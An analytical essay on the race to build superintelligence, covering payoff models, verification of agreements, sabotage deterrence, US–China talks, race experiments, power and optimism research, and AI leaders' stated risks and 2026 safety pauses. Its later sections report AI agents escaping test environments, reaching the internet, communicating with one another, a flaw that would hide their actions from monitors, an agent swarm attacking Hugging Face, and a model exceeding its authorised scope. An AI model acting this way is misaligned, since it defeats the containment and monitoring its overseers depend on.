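Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, new government AI safety institutes and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are better evidence of public and scientific concern than of government priorities. A government that put C at 2 could sincerely sign such a declaration and still race against an equal it didn't trust. By 2025 the White House was calling for global dominance in AI.

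### Could the countries trust an agreement?

Those who favour racing reply that nobody could verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see, and that auditors, whistleblowers and mechanisms built into chips could provide further evidence. They draw on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also expose military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later suggested that this problem is smallest when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and the economy doesn't depend on it. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but think superintelligence projects would meet both.

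That looks doubtful in late 2026. Developers sell their most advanced systems and also use them to build the next ones, so an inspector would have to decide when ordinary product development had become a superintelligence project. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but governments would have to keep lowering it. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need fewer than 4,000 in three years. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that such progress, or methods for spreading training across many sites, could make control harder.

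The more a country could gain by cheating, the more reliable verification has to be. In the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, a country that secretly races alone gets 3 instead of 5, so it has no reason to cheat even without verification. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 6, and that a rival that discovers the cheating will race too, leaving both with 1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 20 per cent. If racing alone is worth 10, cheating is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 56 per cent. Verification also has to detect the cheating early enough for the rival to catch up.

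Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a halt, has argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of such a conflict might be enough enforcement once leaders understood the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions, but say there are few concrete proposals.

### If alignment proves tractable

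Racing alone could be worth more than a halt if alignment proved manageable, and the race would then be a prisoner's dilemma again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this case before arguing against it. Researchers may need highly capable systems to learn how to align them, since findings from weaker ones may not carry over, and capable AI could do much of the research itself. Slowing AI down would then slow safety research, as well as delaying cures and economic growth. In the moratorium model, lowering the risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent raises the C at which countries level in the race would honour a mutual pause from 1.6 to 2.9.

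Critics of racing argue that it gives researchers less time with each system. If developers move twice as fast, they replace each generation of AI in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if a developer feels unable to stop when its system fails them. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was meant to build an automated alignment researcher, after reportedly failing to give the team the fifth of the company's computing power that it had been promised.

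The point about time is not conclusive. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, half the time might be more than enough. But solving alignment wouldn't remove the other dangers. An aligned system does what its owners intend, so it could help them seize power, and a rival would have even more reason to attack a project it expected to succeed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative that relies on threats instead of trust. Under "mutually assured AI malfunction," each power would threaten to disable any rival project that aimed at superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an escalation from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres only as a last resort. If every government expected this, none would try to build superintelligence. Katzke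 and Futerman count preventive attacks among the dangers of racing, but this proposal would use the threat of them to stop the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres, mainly as a way to gain time, but doubt that the threat would work for long. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make easy targets. If those data centres became secure against spies and hackers, missiles would be the only way left to attack them, and a government that wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system might fire them. The threat also works only if every major power knows about it and believes it. A government that had missed the warning, or thought it was a bluff, could start a war by continuing its research.

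They are also unsure how deterrence would affect the AI itself. Each country would want systems that were good at watching and obstructing its rivals, which might encourage AI to seek power. On the other hand, the delay would give researchers more time to work on alignment. Countries could use that time better under an agreement than under threats alone, because they could share safety research and inspect each other's work. But sabotage might create too much hostility for them to reach an agreement.

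Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has since become more openly worried about the technology. In November 2026 he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they set up new bodies to manage trade, but these didn't cover AI, advanced chips or military technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits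 of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence."

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." The incident channel might help most by reducing the risk of preventive attack, because a government that can ask about an alarming event is less likely to mistake an accident for an act of war.

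Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all major military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi had called for the two countries to work together so that AI "remains under human control." KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI on 20 November but did not say what they would require or when they would apply.

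None of the announced measures limits how capable an AI either country may build, or how fast. A rule requiring people to give military orders would still allow both countries to develop superintelligence. The competition also continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent abroad. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times), Bessent calls the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

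Katzke and Futerman argue that modest verification could create some initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other comply. Shared testing methods and a working incident channel could be a start, but they would show only that each country reports accidents, not that it would give up a chance to win. Trump and Xi plan to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could begin to define the guardrails.

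## Does a large prize change how people judge and take risks?

The payoff tables assume that each side judges its risks correctly. The people who run AI companies may not, and the size of the prize could be one reason. But a large prize could also lead someone to build AGI without distorting anyone's judgement.

Under the earlier formula, a larger prize raises the risk threshold. If catastrophe again counts as 0, a developer who puts the risk at 60 per cent in both cases will hold back when success is worth twice as much as the status quo, but build when it is worth ten times as much.

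Now suppose success is worth only twice as much, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent, but the developer badly wants to build and gradually comes to believe that the risk is 40 per cent. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people lean towards the conclusion they want. Finally, suppose nobody's estimate changes, but the prize attracts many developers who honestly disagree about the risk. Those with the lowest estimates go ahead, so the selection effect leaves optimists in charge of development.

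The remedy depends on why a developer takes the risk. Better evidence about the danger might stop a developer who underestimates it, but not one who knowingly accepts it. Replacing an over-optimistic company head would achieve little if the most likely successor were another optimist.

### An experiment with a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company competing for "technological supremacy." In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in that round. If one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, they earned 2.4 and 0.6 units respectively. If both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each, and if both chose Safe they earned 1 each.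 From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

A player who won or tied could lose all their earnings from the race to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. A player who lost the race kept the small payments from each round.

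The table shows what each player could expect from a nine-round race and how often the volunteers chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

Two players who always chose Unsafe did very badly when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. But against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win outright, and in a nine-round race it was worth about 99 units even at that maximum risk. Players therefore had a strong reason to get slightly ahead.

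The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. They had preregistered two main hypotheses, meaning they recorded them before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. They also expected people who took more risk in a separate lottery task to choose Unsafe more often, but those people did not.

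Players in the 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often than the others, but the researchers added that group later, after seeing that people had not behaved as their model predicted. The group was also 69 per cent South African, compared with 23 per cent for the 60 per cent group. The difference in Unsafe choices was not significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

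### What went with unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han then explored which events in a race predicted an Unsafe choice, using 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The opponent's last move was the clearest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.607 in their fullest regression. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 per cent.

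The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead had a coefficient of −0.296, so being a step behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out players' first moves. It also disappears in other situations. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the coefficient is about +0.17, so those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

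In the preregistered regression, the coefficients are 0.282 for the opponent's last move and −0.286 for position, and both narrowly miss significance. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. Someone who always takes risks will often be in front, even if being in front doesn't affect their choices.

The experiment cannot show how a larger prize would affect players, because the prize was 100 units in every race. A player's setback harmed only that player, so no one had to decide whether to endanger others. The screen also displayed each player's current risk, which left little room for wishful thinking about it. The study does show that people will often take large, clearly stated risks in a race, and that their general taste for gambling doesn't predict who will.

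Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared them with the volunteers. They first repeated the earlier regression on the published data and got nearly identical coefficients, 0.606 for the opponent's last move and −0.295 for position. This confirms the arithmetic but is not a replication, because the players were the same people. Fernández Domingos and Han also co-wrote this paper.

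The comparison is more useful for showing how much the volunteers differed from one another. In the first five rounds, they chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time on average, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A clustering program found eleven common patterns of play. The volunteers showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Some volunteers hardly ever took a risk and others almost always did, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Because only a few people run the leading AI companies, how those particular people treat risk may matter more than how people behave on average.

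Language models are not a good substitute for the volunteers. Telling a model to be very bold instead of very cautious raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas the volunteers who had been boldest in the lottery task played much like the most cautious ones. A plausible series of moves also doesn't prove that a model understood the game. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state correctly only 22 per cent of the time.

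### Contests with different rewards

Other experiments have varied what people could win in tournaments, where pay depends on rank. Fernández Domingos and Han summarise work by Nieken and Sliwka (2010), Eriksen and Kvaløy (2014), Spadoni and colleagues (2018) and others, which found that people often took more risk when their chance of winning was low or when more of the reward went to the winner. The effect also varied with the rules, gender and whether someone had won before.

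Neither finding requires anyone to misjudge a risk. Suppose a contestant is four points behind before the last round, and a safe move will give each player two more points. The alternative is a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of gaining ten points and a 70 per cent chance of losing five. The gamble loses half a point on average, but it is the only way to win.

Suppose a contestant has a 30 per cent chance of winning a gamble and loses £10 if it fails, an expected loss of £7. With a prize of £20, the expected winnings are £6, so the contestant should play safe. With a prize of £30, they are £9, so the contestant should gamble. The larger prize changes the decision but not the contestant's estimate of the odds, which is correct in both cases.

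Professionals competing for large rewards also seem to respond to their position. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied weightlifters, whose risk-taking can be measured because they must announce the weight of each lift in advance. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those far behind took less. If AI companies behaved the same way, a close second would take more risk than a distant fifth. But weightlifters risk only their own results, while AI companies could also endanger other people.

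### Power and optimism

Testing for motivated reasoning requires measuring what people believe as well as what they do. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people can reach the conclusion they want only if they can find reasons for it that seem sound. Few people could persuade themselves that a fair coin will land heads nine times out of ten. People can much more easily find reasons to believe what they want about the danger of superintelligence, because informed people disagree widely about it and there are no past cases to count.

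The closest large body of research is on people who have power or feel that they do, not people who hope to win it. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reported five studies. People with a stronger sense of power judged risks more optimistically, as did people who were made to feel powerful. Those made to feel powerful were also more willing to have unprotected sex. In a face-to-face negotiation, people who felt powerful took the risk of revealing more about what they wanted. Optimism about the risks explained these effects, but confidence in their own abilities did not. The effects were weaker when powerful people felt responsible for others.

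A press release on Newswise extended the findings to chief executives and heads of state, although the participants were students. Researchers have since questioned whether the findings hold even for students. In experiments on power, participants often write about a time when they had power over somebody. This exercise gives them no actual power, and it may lead them to guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly.

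*The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) compared this method with one in which some participants decided how to divide lottery tickets among five others. The study included 1,632 people. The writing exercise made participants more likely to guess the hypothesis. Power had a small effect on how much risk people said they would take, but no significant effect on either of two tasks in which their choices affected their earnings. This is a serious problem for the theory, because the heads of AI companies make choices with real consequences.

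Other evidence points the other way. *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking* (Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska, 2022) found that Polish adults made to feel powerful invested more and chose riskier gambles, in tasks where their choices affected their rewards. They were also more optimistic than people made to feel powerless, but they did not see the choices as less risky. If power works this way, a powerful person could estimate a danger accurately and still take the risk because of a general optimism. Asking AI leaders for their risk estimates would not reveal this optimism.

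The methods used to make people feel powerful in experiments have a mixed record. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* reports two preregistered studies in which common methods had no significant effect on how powerful people felt. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, including Galinsky, replied to earlier doubts in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (2017), arguing that the writing exercise depends on how easily people remember an occasion when they had power. This explanation may be right, but it means that the exercise is an unreliable substitute for holding power. A related claim, that standing in an expansive pose makes people feel powerful and take more risks, has replicated poorly. FORRT's record of replications, *Power Posing*, lists two failures and one mixed result.

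The largest review is more favourable. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey, combined 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants. It supports the theory that power draws people's attention to rewards, improves their mood and makes them act more freely, and it found that emotion plays a larger part in this than thought. Sabey told the W. P. Carey School of Business, in *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), that power enhances "what would normally be there," which includes helpfulness as well as recklessness. Combining so many samples averages out chance errors, but it would not remove the bias if many of the studies used methods that led participants to guess the hypothesis. Khademi and colleagues report that more than half of the manipulations in 399 earlier power experiments used such methods.

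Holding power and feeling powerful can also have opposite effects. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 154 papers and found that actual power directly makes people more inhibited, but also makes them feel powerful, which makes them less inhibited. Anderson and Galinsky's results suggest that responsibility might be one reason for the direct effect. Someone who runs a large company answers to staff, investors and regulators, unlike a student writing about a memory.

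Research on the desire for power is more relevant to whether a large prize changes judgement. Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen (2025), in *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences*, found that people with a strong desire to dominate others took more risks and were more likely to see risks as beneficial. This fits the idea that wanting power distorts judgement, but it could equally mean that people who like risk also like to dominate. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to offer randomly chosen people a larger share of power and then ask everyone to estimate the same danger, which none of these studies did.

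### Why the most optimistic developer builds

Whoever builds AGI may be over-optimistic even if everyone judges the risk without bias, because those who err on the side of optimism are more likely to build it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody, and each acts if it seems worthwhile. The members' judgements may be right on average, but the action goes ahead if just one of them overestimates its value by enough. This becomes more likely as more people are able to act.

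Suppose the true risk from building AGI is 30 per cent, and each developer would build only if it thought the risk was below 20 per cent. The developers make independent estimates that are right on average but vary, with about two-thirds falling between 20 and 40 per cent (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points). Some developers will build, even though none should, because their estimates happen to fall below 20 per cent.

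| Number of developers | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one builds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 16% |
| 2 | 24% | 29% |
| 5 | 18% | 58% |
| 10 | 15% | 82% |

Developers whose estimates fall below 20 per cent put the risk at about 15 per cent on average, half its true value. They have made an ordinary error and were as likely to overestimate the risk, though to an outsider this looks like motivated reasoning. A large prize makes the problem worse by attracting more developers, even if it doesn't influence what any of them believes.

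The example assumes that the five developers' errors are independent. Real developers read the same papers and hire from one another, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If half of the variance in their errors were common to all of them, the chance that at least one would build would fall from 58 to about 41 per cent. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would be 16 per cent, as with a single developer.

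Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share what they know, or act only when the group as a whole would approve. If the five developers averaged their independent estimates and followed the result, the chance of building would fall to about 1 per cent. If they couldn't talk to one another, each could set a stricter limit and build only when its own estimate was below about 12 per cent, which would bring the overall chance back to 16 per cent. However, a developer that thinks its rivals are careless has little reason to adopt a stricter limit alone.

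Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If the true risk were 10 per cent and any of the five could stop the project by estimating the risk at more than 20 per cent, they would block a worthwhile project 58 per cent of the time. The curse is therefore a reason to pool judgements, but not always a reason for caution. Caution may still make sense for AGI, because a mistaken launch, unlike a mistaken delay, may leave no time to reconsider.

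The same kind of selection can happen inside a company. If worried researchers such as Coxon resign and calmer ones stay, the staff become more optimistic on average even though nobody has changed their mind. Investors who think the danger is small are also more likely to fund a laboratory.

### From volunteers to the heads of AI companies

Most of this research studied situations very different from a company building AGI. The volunteers in the race experiment made quick decisions alone for a prize of £2. The head of an AI company has advisers and a board, decides over months or years, and would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else. These differences could make someone in that position more careful than a volunteer. But the volunteers knew exactly how much danger they were in, whereas an AI company has to estimate it, often using research by its own staff.

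The tendency to match a rival's unsafe move may carry over best to AI companies, because they watch one another closely and theoretical race models predict the same response. But speeding up after a rival does may be a correct calculation, so it isn't evidence of bias. The most relevant evidence on power comes from studies of chief executives. Sekścińska and colleagues cite research in which firms with more powerful chief executives took more excessive risks. But boards that want bold strategies may give their chief executives more power, so this doesn't show that power made them reckless.

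The argument from selection depends least on psychology. It assumes only that several developers can act alone and that their estimates of the risk differ. But it cannot show that any one head of a company is too optimistic, since the one with the lowest estimate might have the best information. The argument also applies to values, since the developer willing to accept the most risk may build even if its estimate is accurate.

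A record of what someone believed before they had a stake would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 30 per cent and later founds an AI company. If the estimate then drops to 10 per cent without new evidence, motivated reasoning is a likely cause. If it stays at 30 per cent, the founder has knowingly accepted the risk. If a founder already put the risk at 10 per cent before having anything to gain, selection is the more likely explanation.

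## What risks do AI leaders say they accept, and how have they acted?

Before they had a stake in AGI, few heads of AI companies recorded how dangerous they thought it was. Altman came close in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, when he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity," according to TIME. But he gave no probability, so nobody can tell whether running OpenAI has changed his estimate.

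### The stated risks

Of the five most prominent leaders, only Musk and Amodei have given a clear numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Musk gave his on a podcast that TIME quotes, and Amodei gave his at an Axios conference. The table also includes estimates from two people who don't run companies. Hubinger's appears in Business Today. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research led to today's systems, has his reported in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei described the benefits he expects from AI. Altman did the same in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which he wrote with Brockman.

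| Person | Chance of catastrophe | What AI could bring | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | 20% of human "annihilation," no period (February 2025) | AI smarter than all humans combined by about 2030 | No single company or person |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% that things go "really, really badly," no period (September 2025) | Cures for most major diseases within 5–10 years, and abundance | Companies under the laws of democracies, ahead of authoritarian states |
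| Sam Altman, OpenAI | No number | Scientific discoveries, treatments, new businesses, national security | People in general, not one person or company |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | No number | Change on the scale of fire or electricity | New international bodies |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No number | Services for people and customers | Many holders, through open-source models |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% of extinction from misaligned AI, within the decade (September 2026) | – | – |
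| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% that AI ends humanity within 30 years (December 2024) | – | Wants Congress to act within about a year |

These estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Musk meant the end of humanity, while Amodei's phrase could also cover a permanent dictatorship. Hubinger counted only extinction caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals. Business Today gives Hubinger's period as both "within the decade" and "within the next decade", so it might end in 2030 or 2036. Spread evenly, his 10 per cent is about 1 per cent a year over ten years, or 2.6 per cent a year over four. Hinton's estimate works out at less than 1 per cent a year, so he may see less danger in the near future than Hubinger does, even though his figure looks higher.

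The numbers also don't show the most risk anyone would accept. A developer who puts the risk at 20 per cent and builds anyway might refuse at 21 per cent, or only at 99. A developer who has no rival and values catastrophe at 0 could justify a 20 per cent risk if success were worth only 1.25 times the status quo, or a 25 per cent risk if it were worth 1.33 times. Curing most major diseases might be worth that much to somebody with no interest in power. Musk's number also covers AI from every company. If he thinks the others would build it without him, he may believe xAI adds very little to the danger, or even reduces it.

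Amodei promises more specific benefits than Musk and gives the higher estimate of the risk, as one would expect if a larger prize made people accept more risk. But with only two people, the larger prize and the higher estimate would belong to the same person half the time by chance. Leaders who give no estimate add little evidence. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out," and Microsoft's Satya Nadella said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving fast. Both have kept investing in AI, but neither claims to be accepting a large risk. The comparison also leaves out people who saw the same prize and refused to take the risk, because they don't run AI companies.

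The leaders' statements about control are no better as a test. All five reject control by a single company, and none proposes that he hold control himself. But most of the arrangements they favor would leave their own companies in place. Amodei wants laws for the leading companies, and Zuckerberg wanted to spread open models when Meta was releasing them. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that OpenAI says it wants many companies to succeed instead of a "sole winner." Hassabis has suggested an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, which might take more power away from his employer, depending on what governments asked it to do.

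Amodei now objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the image of "grim cosmic dice" and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small." He could still put the overall risk at 25 per cent if he thought people were likely to choose badly. For example, if the risk were 2 per cent with good choices and 40 per cent with bad ones, a 60 per cent chance of bad choices would make the overall risk about 25 per cent.

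Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe careful management can control the danger, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of joining the race to improve it. Amodei traces this belief to his early years in the field, before Anthropic existed. If he remembers correctly, Anthropic's success didn't cause the belief, but he wrote this account about ten years later.

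Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees with Amodei about the risk. He thinks making it very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks it would probably also take an international agreement. If Lifland is right, Amodei could be sincere and still be running a far larger risk than he thinks.

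### A pledge that depends on the lead

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The new condition suggests fear of rivals. A company could sincerely think that stopping alone would make the world less safe because a careless competitor would overtake it. But a company that only wanted to win would choose the same condition, since it would also refuse to stop in a close race.

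Whatever the motive, the revised pledge protects people least in a close race, which is when the model by Armstrong and his co-authors predicts that developers will take the fewest precautions. Leads are now so short that Anthropic may seldom have one it considers significant.

Other leading AI companies have changed their policies, as Anthropic did. The Business Times reports that nine of the 12 leading companies had set thresholds at which a model would require caution, then moved them as competition increased. This pattern is too common to be explained by one founder's ambition. Competition can explain it, but that includes both the fear of a dangerous rival and the ordinary fear of losing customers and investors.

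### The calls to slow down

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay about an intellect that its makers don't fully understand. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes him as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He also conceded that OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models, reading the reasoning they write out, was becoming less reliable. The same day, OpenAI announced that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work.

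Two days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Jacob Coxon was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted by Business Today, and he accused both of gambling with people's lives. According to Parekh's *AI* newsletter (2026), he thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

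Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, which he estimated at more than 10 per cent, but he stayed at Anthropic. The two therefore seem to differ less about the size of the risk than about whether someone who fears it should work there. Hubinger leads research meant to reduce the danger, while Coxon's work had made models more capable. Someone in Hubinger's position can reasonably think he does more good by staying, though this belief is also convenient for someone who wants to keep his job.

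More than a thousand people signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They included Coxon, who had just resigned in protest, and Pachocki and Amodei, senior figures at the two companies he accused. Signing required very little of a company, because nobody had to slow down until others agreed to.

That weekend Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

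Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democracies would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and those democracies would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators could find and report dangerous practices, but their presence alone wouldn't slow development. The steps that would slow it depended on other companies and governments. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead.

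Altman agreed on the need to slow down and said of the evaluators, "we will do the same," according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," without committing xAI to anything. Hassabis called the plan the right path. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

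Amodei also answered Coxon in an interview with CNN. He accepted the criticism of the race, saying that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but not the criticism of Anthropic. He called the company a "most responsible player" and said that Coxon "wasn't calling out to us" but to the whole industry, although Coxon had accused Anthropic by name.

Fear of rivals and a sincere belief that the danger had grown both explain the September calls better than a desire to attract investors or avoid regulation. A company that wants more time but is afraid to stop alone has good reason to ask for a common limit. Business Today reports that many investors sold shares after Amodei's essay, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list theirs. The White House was not threatening strict rules either. Trump called the fears a "hoax," and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of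 advisers on science and technology, said that companies with dangerous models should slow down themselves instead of asking the government to intervene.

### OpenAI's pauses

The table lists the main decisions of 2026 in which companies gave up time or a release and cited safety.

| Company | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the large run | The escape of its agents in July |
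| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October release shelved | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Meta | Launch of Muse | "Months" | Safety and security |
| Anthropic, November | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |
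| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No end date | Better detection of misuse |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in August and moved resources into safety. But according to OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on 28 August. Six days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its highest level of cyber danger, though the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

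The September pause began when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

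OpenAI describes its new methods, including an offline environment for the models it is developing, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published three weeks after the restart. Outside experts had confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

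OpenAI later said it had paused at a "real competitive cost," according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is plausible, since the 11-day pause lasted more than a fifth of the seven weeks that the median top model has held first place, by Epoch AI's count. A company that cared only about winning might not have paused voluntarily, but OpenAI had other reasons to stop. It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and every further escape could bring lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws.

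The restart is easiest to understand if OpenAI's leaders saw the problem as one of containment, because engineers can find and repair the flaws in a test environment and then go back to work. But in September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had described a deeper problem, which was that nobody knew how to align and monitor the models well enough. That problem remained when OpenAI resumed after dealing with the immediate danger, since a more secure test environment doesn't solve it.

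OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had a finished model to sell. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes the problem that led to the decision. OpenAI also had a business reason to shelve the model, since few customers would want an agent that exceeds its instructions. It had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, so it lost one release but continued the series.

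### Meta's delay and Wang's warning

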